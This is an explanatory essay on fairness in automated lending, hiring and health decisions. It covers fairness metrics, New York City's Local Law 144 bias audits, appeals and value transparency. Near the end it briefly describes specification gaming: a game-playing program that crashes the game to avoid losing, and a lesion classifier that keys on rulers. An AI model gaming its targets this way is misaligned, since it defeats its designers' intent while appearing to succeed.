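# Value transparency and appeals as complements to formal fairness reports in automated decisions

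## Three questions about the fairness of an automated decision

Banks, public agencies and employers use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a benefit or a job interview. An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or materially shapes. This includes decisions made by a person who relies, in whole or in part, on a system that only supplies information, as in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021). The decision subject is the person the decision concerns, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system, whether or not it built the software.

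Deployers accused of unfairness often respond with statistics. A formal fairness report compares a system's outcomes or errors across groups, such as men and women, using stated statistical measures. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that audits of this sort have become standard practice in hiring and that vendors use a passed audit as a selling point. But people can have complaints about an automated decision that involve no comparison between groups. Value transparency and appeals deal with complaints of that kind. Following one decision from start to finish is the easiest way to see what each is for.

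### How a lender automates a decision

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish three kinds of automation in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their book on fairness and machine learning. In the first, programmers turn existing written rules, such as an income limit for a benefit, into code. In the second, an organisation trains software to copy judgments that people used to make informally, such as teachers' marks for essays. In the third, an organisation uses data to work out the rule itself, by finding which facts about people went together with some outcome in the past. Predicting repayment from the histories of earlier borrowers is the third kind, and an invented lender, Calder Loans, illustrates the steps.

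Calder's managers want to make a profit by lending to people who can afford to borrow. That goal is too vague for software to predict, so they first choose a target, which is the measurable outcome that the system will predict. Their target is whether a borrower gets through two years without falling ninety days behind. This can differ from the goal, because a borrower who keeps up her payments by going without heating counts as a success. Barocas and colleagues observe that decision makers mostly settle for a target on which data are easy to get.

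Calder has records of what its past borrowers put on their application forms, what their credit files contained, and whether they repaid. It has no repayment records for people it turned away. A developer runs software over the records to find the weighting of the application and credit-file information that best predicts the target. The resulting model gives each new applicant a score, which at Calder is an estimated probability of repayment. If the estimates are sound, about 81 of every 100 applicants with a score of 81 per cent would repay, but the score does not show which ones.

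Somebody still has to pick the threshold, the score an applicant needs for approval. Calder earns $300 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses $1,700 on one that goes bad. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the expected gain from lending is 300*p* − 1,700(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 1,700/2,000, or 85 per cent. So the managers set the threshold there. Calder lends to applicants who reach it and sends the rest a rejection letter.

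One of the letters goes to Joan Petrie, who scored 81. The main reason it gives is her short time in her current employment. Four months earlier, Joan left a salaried job to work for herself, with eighteen months of work already under contract. Calder's form has a box for time in the current job but none for contracts. The story stipulates that Joan would have repaid the loan, though a real lender could not check this, since an applicant who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it. Hers is therefore a wrongful refusal, meaning a refusal of someone who met the condition that the designers wanted the system to detect. If Calder refuses 100 applicants with her score, it turns away about 81 who would have repaid, but ends up $8,000 better off than if it had lent to them all.

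Cobbe and colleagues describe the process as starting earlier than this, with the commissioning of the system, and ending later, with the effects of decisions and any investigation of them. They argue that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or in an assumption somebody made while designing it. At Calder, the form has no box for contracts, and an engineer who inspected only the model could miss that.

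### What Joan can ask

Joan may suspect that Calder turns down women more readily than men. She may think the rule is bad for everyone. Or she may accept the rule but think it gave the wrong result in her case. Evidence that resolves one of these complaints can leave the others unresolved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* attributes the underlying distinction to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1974 that what a person is due sometimes depends on how other people fare and sometimes does not. Whether Calder treats groups alike is a comparative question, so it cannot be answered from Joan's letter or file. Answering it takes a large number of decisions, sorted by group, which is what a formal fairness report uses. Analysts might compare the share of women and of men whom Calder approves, or the share of reliable payers in each group whom it refuses.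 These measures can conflict, and people disagree about which of them matters.

Can Calder defend its rule? The managers counted only Calder's money when they set the threshold. Suppose they also put a cost of $200 on each refusal of someone who would have repaid, to represent that person's loss. Lending is then the better choice whenever *p* exceeds 1,700/2,200, or about 77 per cent, and Joan gets her loan even though her application, the data and the model are unchanged. The threshold is a value-laden choice, meaning a design choice that could reasonably have been made differently and whose options differ in their effects on things people care about. Making the model more accurate would not determine how much weight an applicant's loss deserves.

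The same gap has received little study even where the stakes are higher. Narayanan notes that most researchers who compare judges with algorithms in pretrial detention avoid asking how much risk should be enough to jail someone. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson addressed that question by asking survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. Other methods might give different answers, but every threshold reflects someone's judgment about how much risk is enough.

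Value transparency means telling the people affected, in terms they can use, which values a system's design serves and how far it compromises others. It may cover the designers' motives or the likely effects of relying on the system. Calder could publish that it sets the threshold at its own break-even point, that it gives no weight to the losses of people who would have repaid, and that the newly self-employed bear many of those losses. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) identifies six value-laden decisions behind prediction-based systems and holds that technical detail usually hides the values in them.

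A harder objection is that Calder should not be scoring people at all. Barocas and colleagues treat this as a question of legitimacy and think it should come before questions about how groups are treated relative to each other. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) takes the same view and adds that debating fairness first tacitly endorses the decision-maker's power. The warning applies equally to statistics, value transparency and appeals, since a deployer can offer all three and still run a system that nobody should run. Anyone seriously defending a rule therefore has to address the option of not automating. Critics can dispute the values a deployer publishes, but publication does not give them the power to stop the system.

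Was the decision right for Joan? Even a very accurate system misjudges some people, so proof that Calder's scores are good on average would not answer Joan's complaint. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Barocas and colleagues cite, calls the underlying problem one of "statistically sound but nonuniversal generalizations". Short tenure is associated with default in this story, but Joan is an exception. Automation makes the problem worse when people have no way to add a fact that the designers did not anticipate. The same chapter describes a system that assessed ill people for a state-provided caregiver. It had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee.

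An appeal is a request by a decision subject to have a decision reconsidered by someone able to change it. It is one form of contestation, which includes any challenge to a decision, to the rule behind it or to the use of the system. Joan could send her contract to a loan officer and ask for a human review, in which a person with the authority and information to change the decision reconsiders it. The outcome depends largely on what the officer is allowed to consider. Her form correctly says that she has been in her job for four months, so an officer who only checks its accuracy will find no mistake and refuse her again. She needs someone who can consider whether the rule, though correctly applied, fails to serve its purpose in her case.

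### Explaining a decision and justifying a rule

The explanation in Joan's letter identifies a cause of the refusal, her short time in the job. A justification would instead show that the outcome, or the rule that produced it, is appropriate by some moral, legal or political standard. This distinction is central to the political theorist Pamuk's account, in *Beyond Transparency*, of how citizens can hold automated government responsible.

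Explanation and justification are easy to confuse because a familiar explanation often carries a justification with it. When people hear that an applicant had no income, most see at once why a lender might refuse. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) argues that people usually use intuition to get from one to the other without noticing. This works less well with machine learning, which deployers often value precisely because it finds relationships that defy intuition. If Calder's model marked people down for applying on a Tuesday, a perfect explanation would not help Joan judge whether that was acceptable. To learn why a model's rules are what they are, Selbst and Barocas would look at how people developed it.

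Counterfactual explanations, a popular kind, tell people what would have to change for the result to change. Calder might tell Joan that she would have qualified with fourteen months in her job. She can plan around that, but Pamuk points out that she must take it on authority, since it doesn't give her a full sense of the reasons for the decision or a way to judge the procedure. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) argues that a legal right to explanations also has practical limits, because it puts the burden of challenging bad decisions on individuals. Few of them are likely to use the right, and the explanations they receive may not help them mount a challenge.

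Pamuk lists five things that a decision-maker might justify: the result in a single case, the decision rule, the choice of what the system optimises, how and how well its builders trained it, and its effects on society. She wants governments to concentrate on the last three, where the political choices lie. Barocas and colleagues note that American law often requires government bodies to show a rational basis for their rules but leaves companies largely free to decide badly. They hold that when the stakes are high enough, any decision-maker owes the people affected some justification, out of respect for their interests. A lender's refusals plausibly meet that test. But a sound justification for setting a threshold at 85 per cent is not evidence that Joan herself would default, so publishing it cannot replace her appeal.

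### Distributive and procedural fairness

Distributive fairness concerns who gets what. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, describe it as a match between outcomes and an accepted norm of allocation, such as equity, equality or need. These norms can easily conflict in lending, where the applicant who most needs the money may also be the most likely to default. At Calder, distributive questions concern who gets loans and who is harmed by the system's mistakes. Formal fairness reports mostly address such questions, and they do so by group.

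Procedural fairness concerns whether the decision-making process is consistent, impartial and open, and whether the person affected can give her side. A process can be unfair in this sense even when its outcomes look well distributed. Barocas and colleagues draw on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman to distinguish two ways a process may be arbitrary. Officials may apply a rule inconsistently, or the rule may have no good reason behind it. Calder's software fixes the first problem, because identical forms get identical answers, but not the second. Researchers define procedural fairness differently. Lindermayr and colleagues place adequate explanation and respectful treatment under a separate heading, interactional justice. Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that procedural fairness in computation rests on a single formal criterion, which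 is much narrower than giving Joan a hearing.

### What makes the instruments complements

The three instruments are complements because each can reveal a kind of unfairness that the others miss. A fairness report can show if Calder wrongly refuses women more often than men. A loan officer who handles one appeal at a time may never notice that pattern, and managers may also miss it, even if they sincerely describe the values they meant to serve. But if the officer reads Joan's contract, she can correct an error that any average would hide.

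A rule can pass a group comparison and still be indefensible, and hiring software is a likely example. Vendors have advertised their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its scores predict job performance. Journalists who tried one video-interview tool found that the same recording scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that might treat every group equally and still be unfit to decide who gets work. A deployer that disclosed what its scores were meant to achieve, and how they harmed the people rejected, would at least open its choice to criticism.

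Narayanan runs a similar test on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Even if the journalists had found no gap, one could still object to detaining people for crimes they have not committed, and to scores that defendants can hardly understand or challenge.

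The points above concern what the instruments can detect. It is an empirical question whether deployers disclose anything useful, people like Joan appeal, and reviewers change their decisions. Narayanan reports that getting decision-makers to adopt meaningful protections such as appeals has been much harder than getting them to fix statistical disparities. One reason is that appeals need staff, and saving on staff was a large part of the case for automating.

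## What a formal fairness report measures and what it leaves out

Most measures in a formal fairness report are ratios of simple counts, so a single table can define the main ones.

The table below is for a second invented lender, Marlow, which loses less than Calder on a bad loan and can therefore accept riskier applicants. Marlow has received 1,000 applications from each of two groups. As with Joan, the example includes whether each refused applicant would have repaid, which no real lender knows.

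| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, would default | 80 | 160 |
| Refused, would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Refused, would default | 120 | 240 |

### The measures

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get a yes. If P(X | Y) stands for the proportion of Y who are X, then:

selection rate = P(approved | group)

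Marlow's selection rate is 80 per cent for group A and 70 per cent for group B. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so group B's ratio is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. American agencies that enforce employment law use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Marlow doesn't make hiring decisions, but its ratio would meet that standard.

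Selection rates ignore whether the decisions were right. Equal error rates, which researchers call equalised odds, bring that in. A system has them if it makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

P(approved | would default, group A) = P(approved | would default, group B)

Marlow satisfies both equations. In each group, it approves 90 per cent of the reliable payers (720 of 800 and 540 of 600) and 40 per cent of the defaulters (80 of 200 and 160 of 400). A reliable payer in either group therefore has a 10 per cent risk of being wrongly refused.

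Predictive parity starts from the approved applicants instead, and requires them to repay at the same rate in every group:

P(would repay | approved, group A) = P(would repay | approved, group B)

Marlow fails here because 90 per cent of approved applicants in group A repay (720 of 800), compared with 77 per cent in group B (540 of 700).

*Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists twenty fairness measures and notes that researchers designed most of them for one attribute at a time, usually with only two values. An analyst who uses a two-value measure for race has to combine several groups into two, which can hide differences among the merged groups.

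### Why the measures conflict

Marlow's analysts have made no arithmetical mistake. The mix of people among the approved depends partly on the mix among the applicants, and the groups differ there: 80 per cent of group A would repay, against 60 per cent of group B. These shares are the base rates. The link is easiest to see in odds:

repayers per defaulter among the approved = repayers per defaulter among applicants × (approval rate of repayers ÷ approval rate of defaulters)

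For group A this gives 4 × (0.9/0.4) = 9 repayers per defaulter, which is the 90 per cent. For group B it gives 1.5 × (0.9/0.4) = 3.375, which is the 77 per cent. Equal error rates make the last factor, 2.25, the same for both groups, so if the base rates differ, the results must too. A lender that approves at least some reliable payers can avoid this only by approving no defaulters.

Alexandra Chouldechova derived a relation of this kind in 2017, in work on reoffending scores such as COMPAS. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They showed that scores can match actual outcome rates within each group and also give people with the same outcome the same average score in every group only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) cites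 that proof for the general point that the standard criteria are incompatible.

Marlow could give up one kind of equality to get the other by raising the threshold for group B alone until 90 per cent of the people it approves there repay, although American lending law might well forbid a separate threshold. Suppose it then approves 450 reliable payers and 50 defaulters in group B. Predictive parity would hold, but Marlow would wrongly refuse 150 of the group's 600 reliable payers, a quarter of them, compared with a tenth in group A, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.625.

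Which measure matters more depends on whose position one takes. A reliable payer in group B has reason to care about her chance of approval. Someone worried about ruinous debt would look at the 23 per cent of approved borrowers in group B who default. The mathematics also takes the base rates as given, though unfair treatment may have contributed to them. If Marlow charges group B higher interest, for example, it could be causing some of the defaults it counts.

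### What the table leaves open

Marlow could publish its impact ratio and error rates, leave out predictive parity, and have a report in which every number is true and favourable. Readers would not learn why Marlow chose those measures, even though that choice involves value judgements, as do the managers' choices of target and threshold.

They also wouldn't learn whether Marlow refuses too many people. It turns away 140 applicants who would have repaid, 80 in group A and 60 in group B. Requiring equal error rates limits the difference between the groups' rates, but not how high those rates are. If Marlow refused half the reliable payers in each group, it would turn away 700 of them, and the first equation would still hold.

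The report also contains only totals, so nobody can use it to identify the 140 among the 500 refused applicants. A refused applicant can learn something about her group's chances from it, but not whether Marlow misjudged her.

A real Marlow would never see the table's last two rows, a limitation that Popoola and Sheppard describe as common to all credit modelling. It could compute selection rates and predictive parity from its own records, but to claim equal error rates it would first need to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid. If 150 of the 300 people refused in group B would have repaid, rather than 60, Marlow's records would be the same, but it would have approved 78 per cent of the group's reliable payers (540 of 690) instead of 90 per cent.

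Even the outcomes it does have may be unreliable. Suppose Marlow's collections staff tend to give customers in group A an extra month before recording a default. Group A's repayment record then looks better than it should, and so does every measure that relies on it.

Two groups can also receive equal outcomes for different reasons. In an example from Popoola and Sheppard, a model approves two financially similar applicants, one from each group, the first because of her credit score and income and the second mainly because of his job history and collateral. To look for such differences, they matched each person in several datasets, including American mortgage records, with someone from the other group who had similar finances and the same recorded outcome, then compared how much each fact contributed to the two scores. They found substantial differences even in models that developers had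 adjusted for equal outcomes. Matching cannot prove that group membership caused these differences, as Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge, but the usual outcome measures would not reveal them.

Finally, the report counts only people who applied. Suppose Marlow's branch staff discourage 200 people in group B from applying, all of whom Marlow would have refused. Group B's selection rate rises from 70 per cent to 87.5 per cent (700 of 800), and the group now appears to do better than group A. If the staff also discourage reliable payers, the report omits them too.

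### Local Law 144

New York City requires a report of this kind by law. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial systems.

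For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If Marlow's table were about hiring, the audit would include selection rates of 80 and 70 per cent and an impact ratio of 0.875. Auditors do not have to find out whether the selected candidates did the job well or whether the rejected ones could have, so the law's audit cannot measure wrongful refusals in any group.

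For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median of everyone in the sample. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men hold the top 20 scores. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) of the auditing firm Holistic AI warned in *Local Law 144* that the median measure misses such differences and can understate bias. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

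Employers must post a summary of the latest audit on their websites, including the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and tell candidates that they use the tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Employers must also tell candidates how to request an alternative process, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes as a right to opt out. Wright and colleagues read this requirement more narrowly, saying that an employer need not provide an alternative unless some other law, such as disability law, requires one. Candidates cannot sue under the hiring law.

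### How many employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York.

The 95 per cent of employers for which no audit was found are not necessarily breaking the law, and Wright and colleagues are careful not to say that they are. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do that, so two companies could use the same software and have different obligations. An employer with no public audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does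 not apply, or may have an audit that it prefers to keep private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

There is some evidence that employers withhold bad results. The 13 distinct reports that the students found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began. Employers have an incentive to withhold such reports because fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could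 help a plaintiff in a much more expensive discrimination case. This doesn't prove that the published sample is skewed, but I think it very likely is.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, 116 in 44 reports. Of these, 53 per cent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the figure of nine low ratios in 386, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios, so a few low ones can appear in a large share of audits. The 2025 sample was also larger and later. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

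Missing data make these results hard to interpret. In 83 per cent of the audits, the tool had evaluated some applicants whose race or sex the employer did not know, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by placing all the unknown applicants in one group and assuming first that the tool had rejected them all, then that it had selected them all. Suppose Marlow had another 200 applicants who did not state their group, and all of them belonged to group B. If Marlow refused them all, its selection rate for group B would be 700/1,200, or 58 per cent, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.875 to 0.73. If Marlow approved them all, the ratio would rise to 0.94.

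Under this worst-case method, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might actually be below 0.8. The method assumes that all the missing people belong to one group, which they do not think is likely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty about ratios that employers report to two decimal places.

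Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The rule has a sound statistical reason, since one decision in a group of ten applicants moves the selection rate by ten percentage points. But it often excludes Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants, and there is then no published evidence about how the tools treat them.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. Auditors may also use test data when real data are too scarce. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, and in one the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to be equal across groups, whatever the actual tool does.

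### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by waiting for complaints. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* quotes a department spokesperson as saying the city had received none. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found only two complaints (Hoodline, 2026).

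Complaints may be few because they don't reach the department, rather than because employers behave well. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 helpline, and DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. A rejected candidate who doesn't know that a tool scored her also has no reason to call.

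The Comptroller's staff also re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. Nobody had fully investigated these, but the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. The department had made little use of its own formal procedures or of the city's technology experts.

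The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it reliant on complaints. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. Those refusals matter more than the acceptances, because better complaint handling does little for people who never complain.

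The department may have become more active since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. A bill introduced in the city council in 2026 would create an office to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI.

Because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, employers with a bad ratio face consequences mainly under other laws. Federal civil rights law can hold an employer liable if its screening practice disadvantages a group and doesn't measure what the job requires. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking that protection. If it weakens, a published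 ratio of 0.6 will pose less legal risk to employers and be less useful to rejected candidates.

### Why the reports are still worth having

Suppose Marlow approved only 420 of group B's 600 reliable payers, or 70 per cent, while still approving 90 per cent of group A's. Another 120 people would receive refusal letters, each giving a plausible reason. None of them could tell from their letter that reliable payers in group B were three times as likely to be refused as those in group A.

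Outsiders can also check published numbers for errors. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because the ratio divides by the highest rate. They also found selection rates that did not match the counts in the same table. The Comptroller's staff could challenge the city's reviews because they could read the same published audits. Lindermayr and colleagues think that formal criteria do badly on explanation, respectful treatment and the right to contest, but still consider them essential because they are precise and auditable. A critic cannot recalculate anything from a statement of values alone. One of the students in Wright's study searched the site of a company that professed to value diversity and to minimise unconscious bias, and found no audit there.

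Many of the faults in New York's audits look fixable. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file audits in a public repository run by the enforcing agency. They want auditors to show how far missing data could change each ratio, and to measure disparities across the whole range of scores while taking into account the thresholds employers actually use. They would also extend the audits to characteristics such as age and disability. Counting the qualified people a tool rejects would be much harder, because employers, like lenders, seldom find out how someone they turned away would have done.

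## What value transparency requires designers to record

Outsiders can learn why Marlow chose its target, threshold and fairness measures only if someone at Marlow writes the reasons down. But building a scoring system involves hundreds of small decisions, so designers first need some idea of which ones to record.

### Which choices carry values

Whether a choice is value-laden depends on its effects, not on what the designer intended. A developer who accepts a default setting without considering it has still made a value-laden choice if another reasonable setting would have changed who was refused.

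In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) argues that machine-learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because people have to make trade-offs to build them. He finds these trade-offs at every stage, from framing the problem and choosing the data to defining fairness and deciding how much to disclose.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson makes the stronger claim that even a superhuman engineer under no commercial pressure could not build a value-free algorithm for real decisions. No finite set of records determines what will happen in the next case, so a developer has to add assumptions, such as a preference for simpler models. A defender of neutrality can answer that these assumptions are purely epistemic, meaning that they serve only to get at the truth.

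Johnson has two replies. The first, adapted from the philosopher Helen Longino, is that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from social ones. For example, American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that ignored average sex differences in metabolism. Treating the male body as the standard kept things simple, and simplicity is supposed to be an epistemic virtue. Twenty years later, researchers found that the usual prescription for women was nearly twice what it should have been.

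Her other reply concerns inductive risk, the risk of error in any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. It is acceptable for software that detects people in images to be wrong a quarter of the time if it only switches on office lights, but it has to be nearly perfect in a self-driving car. The accuracy required therefore depends on who gets hurt by the errors.

Designers have good reason to record who made each choice, because a developer could claim that the model only supplies a probability and that somebody else decides what to do with it. Johnson considers this defence for COMPAS, whose maker's guide puts the risk score in the first of five steps and leaves the rest to officials. She grants that her argument might not apply to a program that only reports probabilities, but thinks such a program would have very little use. She also cites evidence that risk scores influence judges.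 The defence would be even weaker at Calder, where the score is compared directly with a threshold, and it would only move the value judgement from the developer to the managers.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks some of these arguments are too quick, because social values do not necessarily settle a question that data cannot. A designer may have an epistemic motive for adding an assumption, simply believing that it is true of the subject. But he agrees that other considerations always enter once people build something real. One of his examples is a 1989 system for reading handwritten digits, which learned from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Somebody had to judge that Buffalo's handwriting was representative enough, and the system made mistakes on styles missing from its training data.

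Sterkenburg also cites the philosopher Ward's warning that, where errors have practical consequences, saying that a choice affects things people care about is close to a tautology. A definition based on effects therefore covers nearly every choice a developer makes, so it can't be the only test of what to record. Developers can also rerun the system with the alternative and see whose decisions change. If a different way of filling in missing incomes changes three decisions in 5,000, a line in the technical file is enough. If it changes 200, mostly for self-employed people, the choice belongs in a record that those people can read.

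### What it takes to inform someone

Philosophers who study values in science distinguish three conditions for transparency, which also apply to machine learning. The first is explicitness, which means that the designer knows the relevant information and can put it into words. The other two conditions depend on this one. Openness means that the information reaches the right audience, and comprehensibility means that the audience can understand and use it. Calder would fail the openness condition if it told only its investors how it sets thresholds, and the comprehensibility condition if it published only a formula.

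Explicitness is the hardest of the three, and one objection to it is that designers may not know their own values. Nobody at Calder decided to work against the newly self-employed. Suppose somebody copied an old paper form that had no box for contracts. If Joan asked the managers about their values, they would sincerely say that they have nothing against people like her.

Recording choices instead of values can avoid part of this problem. A developer can answer "What did the form leave out, and who would have filled it in?" without any self-examination. But she cannot list an alternative that nobody thought of, and the missing box may well have been such an alternative.

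The conditions apply to different kinds of information. Epistemic transparency covers the grounds for a result and its uncertainties. Ideally, experts lay out every reasonable option with its uncertainties and leave the value judgements to the people who rely on the result. Most tools for explaining machine learning aim at something like this. They vary the inputs to see which ones change a score, or they give the score a margin of error.

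That ideal is hard to meet. There are too many options to analyse, many readers can't use statements about probability, and part of what experts know is practical skill they struggle to put into words.

Value transparency is a more modest requirement under which designers may make the value-laden choices themselves, provided they tell people which values are involved. Readers then have some warning if a system promotes values they reject. They can redo the analysis with other priorities or, if they find out early enough, press for a different choice.

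Retrospective value transparency discloses the values that motivated or influenced the designers, such as "We wanted to protect our margins." Prospective value transparency discloses how relying on the system is likely to affect things people value, and which values would justify relying on it. For example, designers might state, "We expect to refuse 30 of every 100 reliable payers who have just become self-employed."

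Well-meaning designers can build a harmful system, so a statement of its likely effects is more useful to Joan than a statement of their motives. Motives are at best indirect evidence of effects, much as a conflict-of-interest notice is indirect evidence of whether a medical paper is reliable. Prospective disclosure can also report the likely effects without explaining how the model produces them. But somebody has to predict those effects correctly, and both sides have to mean the same thing by the words. If Calder promises "responsible lending", Calder may mean few defaults, while an applicant may take it to mean a fair hearing.

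### When designers' motives are enough

Disclosing motives works best for problem formulation, the step in which designers turn a loose goal into something a computer can predict. Suppose an employer wants software to find good employees. Sales figures are easy to collect, but they capture only part of what the employer wants. Managers' ratings of teamwork come closer, but they are unreliable and may reflect the managers' prejudices. The designers can state their goal, why they chose sales figures, and what they gave up by doing so. The values behind these decisions are fairly easy to identify, even if nobody has discussed them as values.

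*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much can depend on this step. It examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this class were being applied to roughly 200 million people a year. Outsiders can seldom do more than probe such software, but these researchers had its inputs and scores, along with later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

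The tool's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but it was built to predict the cost of their care. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The gap arises because unequal access to care means the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12 per cent more. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

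Cost was an understandable target because insurance records contain plenty of cost data and, by some measures of accuracy, cost looked like an effective stand-in for health. A record that listed "purpose: find the sickest patients" next to "target: cost of care" could at least have led someone to ask who gets less care than they need. I doubt that would have been enough. Many people could have read both entries and seen nothing wrong, and measuring the harm required separate data on illness.

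The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. Of the 58 studies in the evidence review *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, 41 examined only ways to reduce bias or disparities.

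### When motives are not enough

Inductive risk makes both kinds of disclosure necessary. Designers can state how much weight they gave to each type of mistake and which fairness measure they adopted. But fairness measures use the recorded outcomes as the ground truth. If those outcomes are a hospital's spending, an audit that compares scores with spending will not reveal who went untreated. Someone must examine the effects directly, using evidence not used to build the system. Once they have found a harm, they can often trace it back to a choice, though a list of the designers' motives would not have been enough to predict it.

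Specification gaming is harder still. It happens when a system meets its designers' written target in a way they did not intend. One program trained to play a computer game found a bug that let it crash the game just before it lost. Another, which sorted photographs of skin lesions, learned that malignant lesions were more likely to have a ruler beside them.

Something similar could happen at Calder without anyone noticing. Its target is whether a borrower goes two years without falling ninety days behind. If its collections staff let existing customers roll overdue debts into new loans, those customers would rarely fall that far behind, and the model would learn to approve them, including some who were getting deeper into debt. The designers could have been sincere about every motive they recorded, and the model would still meet its stated target.

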